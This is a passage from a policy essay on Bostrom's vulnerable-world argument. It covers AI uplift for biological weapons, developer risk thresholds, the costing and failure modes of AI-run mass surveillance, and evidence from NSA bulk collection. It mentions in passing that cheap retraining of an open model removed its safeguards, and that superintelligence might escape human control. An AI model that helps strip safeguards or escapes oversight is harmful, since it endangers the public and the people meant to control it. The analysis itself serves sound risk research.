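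Automation might eventually reduce the need for manual laboratory skill as well. Turner's *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into a molecular biology experiment and run the equipment. People still had to build the laboratory, prepare the chemicals and deal with some of the breakdowns. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells, and Turner points out that they don't show that a novice could do dangerous work.

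### What the developers have concluded

Anthropic's own assessments have become more worrying over the same period. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help groups such as a moderately well-funded team with expert support create new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

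In April 2026 the company found it hard to tell whether Mythos Preview had passed CB-1. By September it had decided that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, had passed it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the newer model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon, but falls short of CB-2. Other companies have similar worries. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites a 2026 safety report which found that several leading developers had added restrictions because they couldn't rule out their models helping novices to develop such weapons.

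A CB-1 model doesn't amount to a Type-1 vulnerability. It could help someone without making them likely to succeed, and many known weapons could not kill 15 per cent of humanity, which is Bostrom's threshold. COVID-19 killed well under 1 per cent, so even a far deadlier weapon might fall short. But if these judgements are right, the skill barrier is falling for at least some biological weapons.

Safeguards on the models keep most users from getting this help. They work only where companies apply them, and companies make mistakes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in these safeguards that ended in April 2026. Anyone who can download a model can also retrain it. Nielsen cites a 2023 experiment in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt's group spent only a few hundred dollars making an open model far more helpful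 to somebody seeking a pandemic agent.

There is little evidence about how many people would use such help to attack anyone. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that Anthropic described five cases in which researchers used its models for biological work that could have aided weapons development. Such work may have an innocent purpose, so the cases can't be counted as five attempted attacks. But they show how hard it is to tell innocent work from an attempted attack, even for a company that can read the conversations.

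### Could AI discover a danger that nobody has imagined?

Nielsen is most worried about superintelligence finding recipes for ruin. He expects it to discover unknown threats ten, a hundred or more times faster than people would, while defences would often depend on institutions that change slowly.

The 1954 Castle Bravo test is some evidence that nature contains unpleasant surprises. American scientists expected the thermonuclear bomb to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had misjudged how one of its ingredients would behave. The fallout caused deaths and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation.

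Nielsen argues that chance has explored only a tiny fraction of the ways matter can be arranged. This answers a possible objection that if ruin were easy, it would already have happened by chance. People who understand a material use what they know to search in the right places rather than at random, and a machine that understood it better could search more efficiently still.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI is already a strong assistant in biology but is less good at predicting which ideas will work. In the April assessment, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to construct catastrophic scenarios with the help of Mythos Preview. Neither they nor the model working alone produced a plan without critical shortcomings, whereas leading experts could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios. The model tended to overcomplicate plans and was poor at telling feasible ideas from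 infeasible ones. Anthropic called it a "force-multiplier of existing capabilities", which implies that it helps experts more than it replaces them.

Anthropic ran a comparable exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model in November, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In a task on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders thought that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but he doubts that this method of testing would show in advance that a model was about to reach that threshold.

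A test unrelated to weapons supports the same conclusion. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to a decision point and asked them what to do next. The best two agents met about 41 per cent of the criteria, which the researchers had based on the laboratory's actual decisions. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. They often showed that they had the relevant knowledge when given a one-sentence hint, so this weakness may be easier to fix than a lack of knowledge.

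Some AI systems work directly with genetic sequences instead of language. IBTimes UK's *AI Creates 16 Brand-New Viral Genomes Never Seen in Nature* (2026) reports a study in which such a system designed complete genomes for bacteriophages. The blogger eukaryote, who has some academic background in the subject, thinks "novel" is too generous a word for them (*Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, 2026). The post compares the system to a language model that is trained on many copies of a famous poem and, given the opening line, writes something very similar. If that is right, the study shows that AI can vary a virus when trained on many of its relatives, which is far from inventing an unfamiliar danger. The blogger still wants the research to stop.

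Nielsen also regards superintelligence itself as a possible recipe for ruin, since it might escape human control and destroy humanity for its own purposes. As long as only a few organisations can build the most capable systems, watching those organisations would reduce that danger more than watching everyone.

### A friendly world or a vulnerable one?

None of these studies can show how many recipes for ruin remain undiscovered. Nielsen says people's views on that depend heavily on their training. Physicists, chemists and biologists have repeatedly seen simple rules produce startling results, such as fire or a nuclear chain reaction, while economists usually haven't. Expertise can also mislead. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off, speaking "as an expert in explosives".

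When Nielsen proposed the Friendly World Hypothesis in 2023, he expected people either to accept or to reject the possibility of recipes for ruin, but he found a third group who didn't want to discuss it. He thinks they accept the friendly position by default. That position made sense when even medium-scale destruction was extremely difficult, but he thinks the last hundred years of science should make people doubt it.

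He already saw a continuum between the two hypotheses, and by 2026 he had come to think we should ask how vulnerable the world is rather than whether it is vulnerable. In 1900, he argues, the great powers could cause enormous mayhem but could not threaten humanity with extinction. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. In 2026, he argues, bioengineering has made "world-changing destruction plausibly available to smaller actors at much lower cost".

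This is a better way to frame the problem, because it allows for a society becoming safer or more vulnerable as its defences and institutions change. But his claim about 2026 is much harder to check than the other two. He removed the section on specific pandemic agents from the published talk because he saw no good reason to collect such details in public. That was responsible, but it means most readers have to rely on his judgement. "Smaller actors" could also mean a small state or a well-funded organisation, which is very different from one person with a grievance.

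Robin Hanson's doubts are strongest on this question. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* he quotes the writer Kevin Kelly's 2012 claim that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could have 200 or 2,000 years earlier. Hanson also warns that "bad cases make bad law", because it is very hard to weigh extreme but unlikely scenarios that require more government against equally extreme ones that require less.

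A reader replied to Hanson that the cost of developing a weapon doesn't stop a thief from stealing it. This isn't very persuasive for nuclear warheads, since nobody is known to have stolen one, but it is much more persuasive for software and AI models, which cost almost nothing to copy once developed.

AI testing has since produced something a little like the data series that Hanson found missing in 2018. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's April assessment, reports a trial in which people planned laboratory work on a virus. Their plans averaged 6.6 critical failures with an older model and 4.3 with Mythos Preview, though nobody produced a complete protocol. These figures measure how much a model helps with planning, not how many people anyone could kill, so Hanson's objection still stands for the historical record. The objection is less reassuring about the next few years, because AI could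 lower the skill barrier considerably before the data showed any increase in deaths.

No known technology fits the whole profile today. Engineered pathogens are the most likely to fit it in the future, especially if AI keeps getting better at giving laboratory advice and the worst imaginable pathogens are possible. Nuclear weapons would fit only if somebody found an easy substitute for the controlled materials, and cyberattacks only if they became far more destructive. Nobody can reliably estimate how likely any of these developments is. Repeating the eight-week laboratory trial with current models would at least show whether AI still gives novices as little help as it did in 2025.

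## What would watching everyone involve, and has AI made it affordable?

If someone discovered a weapon that almost anyone could make at home, police would have to notice the preparations in any kitchen or garage, perhaps within hours. Bostrom outlines a system that might do this, the "High-tech Panopticon", named after an eighteenth-century prison design in which inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching them.

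### The freedom tag

In Bostrom's sketch, everybody wears the freedom tag around the neck, and its cameras and microphones point in several directions. He considers it only slightly more advanced than today's ankle tags, police body cameras and mobile phones. He gave it an Orwellian name to remind readers of all the ways a state could use such a device. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most indoor spaces and vehicles, so the scheme would also require sensors in most of the world's buildings.

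The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. AI programs classify the wearer's activity, hand movements and nearby objects in real time. If a program detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a huge office complex that operates day and night. A "freedom officer" there watches and listens, then decides what to do. The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag to ask for an explanation or a better view, or can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Police may arrest a wearer who ignores repeated warnings.

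Bostrom's scheme includes several privacy protections. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can also hide faces and name tags until investigators need them. AI programs and human supervisors watch the officers to prevent abuse. In a note, he suggests the public could do some of the reviewing. The system would send an anonymised clip to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities would receive the full version only if at least ten of them voted to investigate.

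A public vote would limit the officers' discretion, but it would take up a lot of the public's time. Each alert needs 100 viewers, so the average person would have to watch 100 clips for every alert that their own tag set off. If each tag set off one alert a month, that would be more than three clips a day.

All these protections restrict who sees the recordings but not how much the tags record, so a government that removed the protections would already have everything it needed to abuse the system.

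Bostrom thinks encryption would not defeat the system, though he accepts that encryption and anonymity tools make it harder to predict how much states will be able to see online. End-to-end encryption prevents anyone between the sender and the recipient from reading a message. But both of them would be wearing tags with cameras that recorded whatever they typed and whatever appeared on their screens, so the authorities would not need to break the encryption.

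*Encryption and Globalization 15 Years Later*, a law article that the security expert Schneier (2026) recommends, finds a substantial gap between the belief that end-to-end encryption always blocks lawful access and the way people send and receive messages today. It also expresses strong scepticism about new government demands to restrict encryption, because banks, businesses and governments depend on it. The Panopticon would depend on it too, since without encryption an eavesdropper could watch anyone through their tag. Bostrom's answer works less well for computing that never appears on a screen, such as a program left running overnight.

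### Is $140 a person less than 1 per cent of world GDP?

Bostrom does not estimate the Panopticon's cost, but he says that if the price fell to around $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

Statistics Times' *World population* puts the number of people alive in mid-2018, the year before Bostrom's paper appeared, at 7.73 billion. At $140 each, the system would have cost $1.08 trillion. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) values the world's output in 2018 at $87.2 trillion at market exchange rates, or $132.7 trillion at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. The cost would have been 1.2 per cent of output by the first measure and 0.8 per cent by the second, so Bostrom's claim was true only at purchasing-power parity.

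Market exchange rates seem more appropriate here than purchasing-power parity, which is a reasonable measure for the wages of local staff. Bostrom bases his optimism on the falling cost of cameras, data transmission, storage and computing, and countries buy most cameras and computer chips at world prices. By market exchange rates, he was slightly too optimistic.

The system would take a smaller share of world output in 2026. With 8.27 billion people, it would cost $1.16 trillion, or about 0.9 per cent of the output that the IMF projects for the year at market rates. Part of the drop is only inflation, because the IMF's figures imply that prices in dollars have risen by about 18 per cent since 2018. If the $140 rose by the same amount, to about $166, the system would cost 1.1 per cent of world output.

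These corrections make little difference to the argument. Bostrom estimates that the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear weapons during the Cold War, enough to pay for more than nine years of monitoring at the price he gives. The distribution of the cost is a bigger problem. In a country with an average income of $1,000, the system would cost 14 per cent of national income, so richer countries would probably have to pay for it.

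Bostrom also thinks that at $140 a person the system would plausibly save money overall, even if it never prevented a catastrophe. It might nearly eliminate many kinds of crime, and countries could then spend less on police, courts and prisons. The savings would depend on whether the system worked as intended and how many people it needed to employ.

### What would the AI cost today?

The easiest part to price is reading what people say. *Do women talk more than men?* (Blue, 2025) describes a 2007 study in which people wore a small recorder that switched on at random intervals. They spoke about 16,000 words a day on average. *Are women really not more talkative than men?* (2025), a larger follow-up, acknowledges criticism that the 2007 sample was small and almost entirely students. It covered 2,197 people in four countries and found that the average had fallen to about 13,000 words a day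 by 2018.

At the higher figure, a person speaks 5.8 million words a year. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and 5.8 million English words come to roughly 8 million tokens. In August 2026 Google charged $0.30 per million tokens to read text with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of its cheapest models. At that price, reading everything one person says in a year would cost about $2.40, and doing so for the whole world would cost about $20 billion, or less than 0.02 per cent of world output.

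Human readers would cost roughly 800 times as much as the model. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would need 64 minutes to read what one person says in a day. At $5 an hour, that comes to about $1,950 a year for each person watched. Covering the world would take over a billion people reading for eight hours every day. Listening live would be even less practical, because covering one person's waking hours would take almost three full-time listeners.

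Earlier surveillance states could record more than their staff could listen to or read, so they had to choose whom to follow. AI removes much of that limit, at least for speech that a machine has already turned into text. It can also search for meaning instead of just matching keywords, though a cheap model may not understand a joke, a threat or a code word.

Bostrom's tag would produce much more than transcripts. According to *Media resolution*, Google's current models use 70 tokens for each frame of video and 25 for each second of sound at the default settings. Tech Dev Notes (2026), which tracks changes to Google's documentation, gives the default video rate as one frame a second. The table applies these rates to 16 waking hours a day, at the same $0.30 per million tokens.

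| What the AI processes | Tokens per person per year | Cost per person per year | Cost for the world | Share of world output at market rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A transcript of the person's own speech | 8 million | $2.40 | $20 billion | 0.02% |
| Continuous sound | 530 million | $160 | $1.3 trillion | 1.0% |
| Sound and one camera | 2 billion | $600 | $5 trillion | 3.9% |
| Sound and four cameras | 6.4 billion | $1,900 | $16 trillion | 13% |

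With a single camera, the AI alone would cost more than four times Bostrom's $140. Processing only the sound would cost slightly more than $140, because the model would be processing hours of silence, traffic and television. One frame a second might also be too slow to follow hand movements, which Bostrom's system is supposed to recognise.

A sensible designer would filter the recordings before sending them to a language model. A simple program on the tag could turn speech into text, ignore a sleeping or motionless wearer, and pass on only the scenes that had changed. To bring the single-camera cost down to $140, it would have to discard about 77 per cent of the material, which seems achievable. But the filter would be a weak point, because the language model could not analyse anything the filter had discarded.

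The model would also need instructions each time it examined a piece of the record. At 500 tokens of instructions once a minute, this would add about $50 a year, although Google charges much less for text it has stored for reuse. Written assessments would raise the total further, and Google charges over eight times as much for text this model writes as for text it reads.

The list prices of Google's cheapest models have risen lately, though falling prices might eventually solve the problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite costs $0.10 per million tokens of text or video, its successor 3.1 Flash-Lite costs $0.25, and 3.5 Flash-Lite costs $0.30. The newer models may well do more for the money. Google also offers a half-price service for work that can wait, but that wouldn't suit a system meant to interrupt an attack. A government that ran its own computers might pay less than any of these prices. But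 a list price is what one more customer pays, and nobody knows what it would cost to build enough computers to serve the whole world at once.

### The costs that AI does not remove

The video would require a lot of storage. At a modest one megabit per second, recording for 16 hours a day would produce about 2.6 terabytes per person per year. The state could delete most of it quickly, but then investigators could not check what a suspect had been doing a few months earlier.

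The number of staff would depend mainly on how often the AI raised an alert. If an officer needs five minutes to review each alert and works 1,800 hours a year, one alert a month from each tag would require about 4.6 million officers worldwide, and one a day would require 140 million. At an average cost of $20,000 per officer, the annual bill would be about $11 per person watched in the first case and about $340 in the second. Fairly small changes in the AI's accuracy could therefore matter more than the price of computing.

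Sensors would add to the cost. Schneier quotes a student newspaper's report that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is spending over $3 million on more than 500 AI cameras for its campus, or roughly $6,000 per camera. A mass-produced tag would cost far less, but the sensors needed in buildings where people could take off their tags might not be much cheaper than MIT's cameras. Police would also have to be close enough to everyone to arrive before an attack, including in remote places that now take them hours to reach.

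These sums suggest that AI has made it cheap to read what everyone says, but that watching what everyone does would still be expensive. A rich country could probably afford a system that did this with good filters and few false alarms. The world as a whole could afford one only if governments gave it the priority they usually give defence.

### How close are existing systems?

Bostrom describes two ways a society might arrive at the Panopticon. In one, people gradually accept one convenient form of monitoring after another, until only a small further step remains. He expects this to be encouraged by consumer products, targeted advertising, the prevention of crimes such as child abuse, and authoritarian governments' wish to suppress opposition. He also imagines versions of the tag that people would want to wear, such as mixed-reality glasses.

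The other way is through fear, since a state that had just seen a few cities destroyed might build the system in a rush. Without the system, it might instead lock up anyone it judged, from unreliable indicators, to have more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting an attack. Bostrom thinks the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter in those circumstances. This gives him an argument for better surveillance, because a state that can see what people are doing has less reason to imprison them on a guess.

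American licence-plate cameras look more like drift. Flock Safety runs an enormous network of them, which police departments across the country use. Cities bought the network to find stolen cars, but police have also started using its existing cameras to search for people. Schneier cites an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which found at least hundreds of searches for descriptions such as a "person on skateboard". Some mentioned a person's race or signs of their political views.

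The cameras at MIT can classify people by age, gender and the colour of their clothes from up to 35 feet away, and can detect loitering and crowds. MIT says it keeps the data for up to 30 days unless it grants an exception. Police in Texas have a contract for a device that they can hide in a van or a backpack. It imitates a mobile phone tower and makes every phone nearby connect to it, whether or not the owner is a suspect.

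These systems still fall far short of the one Bostrom describes. They cover certain roads, buildings and neighbourhoods, and record very little of what people do at home. Police also use many of them to search for people they already have a reason to look for, whereas the Panopticon would have to identify people whom police had no prior reason to look for.

A recent mistaken arrest shows how the human review in Bostrom's sketch could go wrong. Thieves had reportedly taken a pair of New Jersey plates numbered 34 03 DTM from a car dealer in Los Angeles. The police report left out the small middle digits, and Flock's software began sending alerts about a Range Rover in Minnesota with the plate 34 10 DTM. Police arrested the driver, a writer who had borrowed the car from its manufacturer. Four other cars with similar plates were setting off alerts in Minnesota that week. Flock said its software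 had worked correctly, because police want alerts for partial matches, and that it trains officers to compare the plates themselves. Bostrom's freedom officers would have the harder task of judging whether a stranger's cooking or chemistry was innocent, while an officer in this case could have prevented the arrest by reading two extra digits.

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, found the same weakness elsewhere. They compared six AI systems: Flock's network; the vans British police use for live face recognition; the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police data platform in China; Sfera, a Russian face-recognition system; SlimmeCheck, which Amsterdam developed to screen welfare applications; and Lavender, which the Israeli military has used to identify potential targets in Gaza.

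The researchers found the same features enabling authoritarian practices in democracies and autocracies, in varying combinations, although they had expected large differences. One was that states combined administrative records, which people had given them for other purposes, and used them in policing or political punishment. Another was that operators often failed to carry out the checks meant to provide human oversight. The study can't establish how common these problems are, because it covered only six systems, all chosen from those with enough public information in English. But it is evidence against the idea that Bostrom's safeguards would work simply because a democracy had adopted them.

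Sania and colleagues also found that surveillance can escape control whether it is centralised or fragmented. Military and security agencies often run centralised systems without formal oversight. In a fragmented system, a company supplies the cameras, a city pays for them and several police forces search the data, so each can blame the others when something goes wrong. Flock and the police did much the same after the Minnesota arrest.

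Companies could limit surveillance by refusing to sell certain services, but a refusal has little effect if a competitor will sell them. Denver, for example, is dropping Flock's cameras, but a commentator Schneier quotes warns that cities that switch to Axon, a rival, may gain little privacy. The developers of the most capable AI models have fewer competitors, so their refusal would have more effect, especially if a government needed a model that could interpret video reliably. Reading transcripts is much easier, and a government could do it with a model that anyone can download, without the developer's permission.

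## Would surveillance prevent the attacks, and would every country have to join?

A system that watched everyone would still have to recognise an attack in time for police to stop it. Bostrom writes that its success depends on how long the attack takes, how observable the preparations are, and whether police can distinguish them from behaviour that nobody wants to ban. He thinks a state that used today's technology to the full could plausibly cope with "a considerable chunk" of Type-1 vulnerabilities. He gives no figures, but some simple ones show how hard these conditions are to meet.

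Suppose that each day of preparation gives the police a 1 per cent chance of noticing an attacker. They would catch 87 per cent of attackers who needed 200 days, but only 1 per cent of those who needed a single afternoon. At 5 per cent a day, they would catch almost everyone in the first group and still miss 19 out of 20 in the second. These estimates are generous to the police, because someone who has stayed hidden for 100 days is probably good at hiding. To prevent quick attacks, surveillance would have to detect nearly every attacker on the first day.

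The freedom tag would help most with observability, since its cameras could record somebody assembling a device in a garage. They would be less useful in the cancer hospitals Sotos imagines, where an attack could look like routine work.

Software raises a similar difficulty. Leong (2020), in *Is some kind of minimally-invasive mass surveillance required for catastrophic risk prevention?*, proposed a system that would look only for threats above a certain scale. A student of information science replied that targeted records, like those American dealers keep of gun sales, might work for synthetic biology but not for cyber weapons. People can write a cyber weapon on any computer, hardly any users do, and skilled users could remove spyware. A tag would be harder to remove, but it would still have to distinguish an attack from ordinary programming.

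### The false-alarm problem

Suppose that 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people are plotters, as Bostrom's estimate implies, and that an AI detector catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It catches 7,920 plotters and misses 80. It also flags about 8 million innocent people, so without other information, the chance that a flagged person is a plotter is about one in a thousand.

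This happens even though the detector is 990 times as likely to flag a plotter as an innocent person, because there are a million innocent people for every plotter. For a flag to be right more often than wrong, whatever triggered it would have to be about a million times as common among plotters as among other people. That might be possible in "easy nukes", since few people have an innocent reason to put metal between two sheets of glass and attach a battery. It might be impossible in biology, however clever the AI, if the cameras recorded nothing that distinguished an attacker from an innocent colleague.

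Bostrom thinks a frightened public would accept jailing up to 100 innocent people per plotter. To stay within that limit, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.01 per cent of people, and the state would still jail almost 800,000 innocent people. In a note he mentions a milder policy, which would only bar people under weak suspicion from getting the necessary equipment and materials. False alarms would then do much less harm, but the policy works only if the weapon needs ingredients that the state can withhold.

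Further checks could also reduce the harm. In the table's hypothetical case, officers review everyone the AI flags, and inspectors then visit everyone the officers still suspect. Each check clears 99 per cent of the innocent people but also clears 1 per cent of the plotters.

| Stage | Innocent people still under suspicion | Plotters still under suspicion | Plotters missed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
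| AI detector | 8,000,000 | 7,920 | 80 |
| Officer's review | 80,000 | 7,841 | 159 |
| Inspector's visit | 800 | 7,762 | 238 |

The two checks remove nearly all the false alarms, but they triple the number of plotters who escape. The real results would probably be worse, because the table assumes the checks make unrelated mistakes. An officer who watches the same clip as the AI may well misread it in the same way. An inspector who visits the house would learn something new, but there might not be time.

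The number of false alarms also depends on the period the error rate covers. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of people each year, the officers have 8 million cases a year to review. If it wrongly flags 0.1 per cent each day, they have 8 million a day, or 2.9 billion a year.

Better AI could reduce both kinds of error, but it would be hard to know whether it had reduced them enough. To be 95 per cent confident that a detector missed no more than one plotter in 8,000, testers would have to stage about 24,000 attacks and see it catch every one. They would also have to guess how plotters behave, while real plotters would be trying to learn what sets off the alarm.

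The harm done by the missed plotters depends on the weapon. If 80 people each destroyed a city of five million, 400 million people would die, or about 5 per cent of humanity. That is a third of the death toll needed to meet Bostrom's definition of devastation, though the resulting economic collapse might still meet it. The same detector would be almost useless against a pathogen that could kill billions in a single release.

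### What did bulk collection achieve?

No country has run anything like the Panopticon. The best-documented evidence about watching people who are not suspects comes from a much less intrusive American programme, in which the National Security Agency (NSA) collected telephone records in bulk. It began after the September 11 attacks in 2001, and from 2006 the NSA ran it under Section 215 of the Patriot Act.

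Certain telephone companies gave the NSA nearly all their call records, which showed the numbers, time and length of each call but not what anyone said. The NSA kept them for five years. Before analysts could search for a number, one of 22 officials had to find a reasonable suspicion that the number was associated with terrorism. The analysts could then see the number's contacts, those contacts' contacts, and a third round of contacts. If each phone had 100 contacts and none overlapped, one search could reach a million phones.

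After Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme in 2013, President Obama said NSA surveillance had averted at least 50 threats. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2014), an independent agency within the executive branch, examined the evidence, including classified material. The intelligence agencies had listed 54 cases in which surveillance "contributed to a success story", but only 12 of them involved the Section 215 phone records. The Board sorted those 12 by how the records had helped, counting some in more than one category.

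| What the phone records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Helped investigators rank urgent leads | 4 |
| Identified an unknown suspect | 1, arguably |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
| Led directly to the discovery of a plot | 0 |
| Directly helped to disrupt a plot | 0 |

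The one previously unknown suspect had sent money to a foreign terrorist group and was not planning an attack. The Board thought the FBI might have found him without the programme. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation's outcome. In theory, the bulk records let investigators search faster, look further back in a suspect's call history and see more of his contacts, but the Board saw little sign that this had produced results investigators could not have got by requesting particular records.

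The Board warned that intelligence work is cumulative, so a tool can be valuable without providing the decisive clue. Its chairman told Congress that the intelligence agencies had been able to correct factual errors in the draft (Medine, 2014, *Statement of David Medine*). Two of the five members disagreed with some of the analysis and with two of the twelve recommendations. Even so, the Board had started from the agencies' own list of successes, which should have favoured the programme.

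Bergen, Sterman and colleagues at the New America Foundation, a think tank, used court records and news reports to find out how investigations of 225 people began (*Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?*, 2014). These people had links to al-Qaeda or similar groups, or were inspired by its ideology, and the authorities had indicted, convicted or killed them since September 2001. Tips from families and local communities started 17.8 per cent of the cases, and informants started 16 per cent. The NSA's bulk phone records played an identifiable part in at most 1.8 per cent, and NSA surveillance of every kind in about 7.5 per cent.

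The 1.8 per cent consisted of four men in a single case. Basaaly Moalin, a taxi driver in San Diego, had sent $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabaab, and the government charged three others with him. The FBI waited two months after the NSA's tip before wiretapping Moalin, although officials had argued that bulk records saved valuable time.

The public record did not show how 62 of the investigations had started. If the NSA had secretly started all of them, its share would rise to 35 per cent. Bergen and colleagues think the government is unlikely to have hidden major successes while it was fighting to save the programmes, though they acknowledge it has sometimes concealed the NSA's role in a case.

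Wittes (2014), in *A Critique of the New America Foundation’s Recent NSA Report*, calls the study "fatally flawed". He thinks a list of American criminal cases is the wrong place to look for the NSA's successes, because the agency mainly gathers foreign intelligence. An operation that disrupted a plot abroad might never lead to an American trial. He also objects that information can matter long after an investigation begins. After the Boston Marathon bombing, for instance, phone records could have helped the FBI find out whether the bombers had accomplices. Finally, 24 of the 105 incidents happened before 2006, when the Section 215 programme took its later form.

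These are good reasons not to treat 7.5 per cent as a measure of the NSA's value. They are a weaker defence of collecting phone records in bulk, because the Board had access to secret material, counted help at later stages of an investigation, and still found little benefit.

Section 702, a separate law, has a better reputation. It lets the NSA collect the communications of particular foreigners outside the United States. Geoffrey Stone, a law professor on a White House panel that reviewed both programmes, called the difference between them "night and day". *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports the government's claim that over 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702. That figure measures how much officials use the information, not how many attacks it has prevented.

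Section 702 expired in June 2026, and *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported in November that some members of Congress wanted to revive it through a defence bill. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) describes a debate over what a lapse means, so a few months without attacks would be weak evidence of what happens without the programme.

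The American record is only weak evidence that the Panopticon would fail. Phone records can't reveal a lone attacker who never calls anyone, but a camera around the attacker's neck might. The stakes are also higher. Bostrom points out that even the September 11 attacks were tiny by the standards of his argument, so a system that wasn't worth having against ordinary terrorism might still be worth having against a weapon that could kill billions.

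Other lessons apply better. Bergen and colleagues think the authorities' main problem was that they didn't understand or share the information they already had. For example, American officials knew before September 11 that two of the hijackers were in the country. Cameras on everyone would give officials far more information that they could misunderstand.

The government's claims about the program's success also turned out to be unreliable. The NSA's director told the Senate in October 2013 that the phone records had been essential to stopping terrorist activity in only one or perhaps two cases. The public learned this only because of a leak. A government that had spent a trillion dollars on surveillance would have an even stronger motive to exaggerate its successes, so people would need independent evidence that the system worked.

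### The holdout problem

Suppose a perfect system covered 99 per cent of humanity, but a country with the other 1 per cent, about the population of Germany, refused to join. On Bostrom's figure, 80 undeterrable people would live there, as many as the imperfect detector missed worldwide. Even a country of one million people would have one such person on average, and others could move there.

Countries have different rules about who may work with dangerous pathogens, and Bostrom notes that a malicious scientist could already seek out the country with the laxest rules. If a surveillance system covered most of the world, attackers would have a much stronger reason to seek out a country outside it.

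The system could sometimes work even if a country refused to join. If the weapon were a bomb, neighbouring countries could search vehicles and cargo at the border, and the holdout's own cities would be in the most danger. Border checks would do much less against a contagious disease, and almost nothing against a cyberattack.

Bostrom therefore says that if one release of a pathogen could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even a single state to go without continuous surveillance or some other almost perfectly reliable way of preventing misuse. A state that refused because its constitution protected privacy would be "a delinquent member of the international community", even if it was admirably governed in other respects. He compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

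Persuasion might not be enough to get every country to join. Each would have to accept the cost and intrusion of surveillance at home, while much of the benefit went to people elsewhere. Bostrom expects some governments to hold out and others to face opposition from their own citizens. By the time one reluctant country agreed, another might have changed its mind.

This is Bostrom's case for global governance. It would have to prevent wars between great powers, stop arms races in weapons of mass destruction, control the most dangerous technologies and make every state police its own territory, but it would not have to run schools or set taxes. Bostrom thinks global governance and ubiquitous surveillance together would be enough to stabilise most vulnerabilities. He admits in a note that one might undermine the other, for example if global coordination made extremely effective national policing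 less likely.

The institution need not be a world government created by agreement. Bostrom writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would "theoretically be satisfactory" if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. That could be faster than negotiation. He adds that if any country had that much power, a weak or latent form of global governance would presumably already exist.

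He is describing what would meet the requirement, and he doesn't recommend that a superpower try it. The attempt would be extremely dangerous, because nine states have nuclear weapons and trying to force surveillance on one of them could start the kind of war that global governance is supposed to prevent. Rivals might also fight to stop any country from becoming that dominant. Even an institution that everyone had accepted could be captured or become tyrannical.

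### Why watching citizens doesn't restrain governments

Domestic surveillance does little about Type-2a vulnerabilities, where states themselves are usually the danger, because the government running the surveillance would also be the one ordering an attack. A state could use surveillance to catch an officer planning an unauthorised launch, but not if the plotters controlled the state. According to Bostrom, the leaders of the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's "nuclear briefcases".

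Stronger control at home can also make a country more dangerous to its neighbours. Bostrom observes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on modern governments' ability to collect taxes, conscript soldiers and spread propaganda. A government that watched everyone could more easily catch draft dodgers and silence opponents of a war.

Surveillance could help if it let countries check that their rivals were keeping to a disarmament treaty. Bostrom allows for this but thinks it equally plausible that stronger domestic surveillance would make Type-2a dangers worse if there were no reliable way to settle international disputes. Governments would also have good reason to refuse such monitoring, since recordings that showed inspectors what weapons scientists were doing could also show a rival where to attack.

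Bostrom's remedy is to inspect governments. A global institution could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons, then send inspectors with whatever access they needed to make sure nobody rebuilt them. Alternatively, it could keep its own arsenal to deter cheating. Either arrangement would require governments to give up powers they have guarded closely, without requiring every citizen to wear a camera.

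Better sensors could even create a Type-2a vulnerability. Nuclear deterrence works partly because an attacker can't be sure of finding all of an enemy's missiles and submarines. Bostrom notes that advances in remote sensing, data processing, AI and drones are already threatening that protection, especially for countries with small and unsophisticated arsenals. If a government believed it could find and destroy every enemy weapon, it would have more reason to strike first, and its enemy would have more reason to fire before its weapons were destroyed.

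## Could the surveillance do more lasting harm than the attacks?

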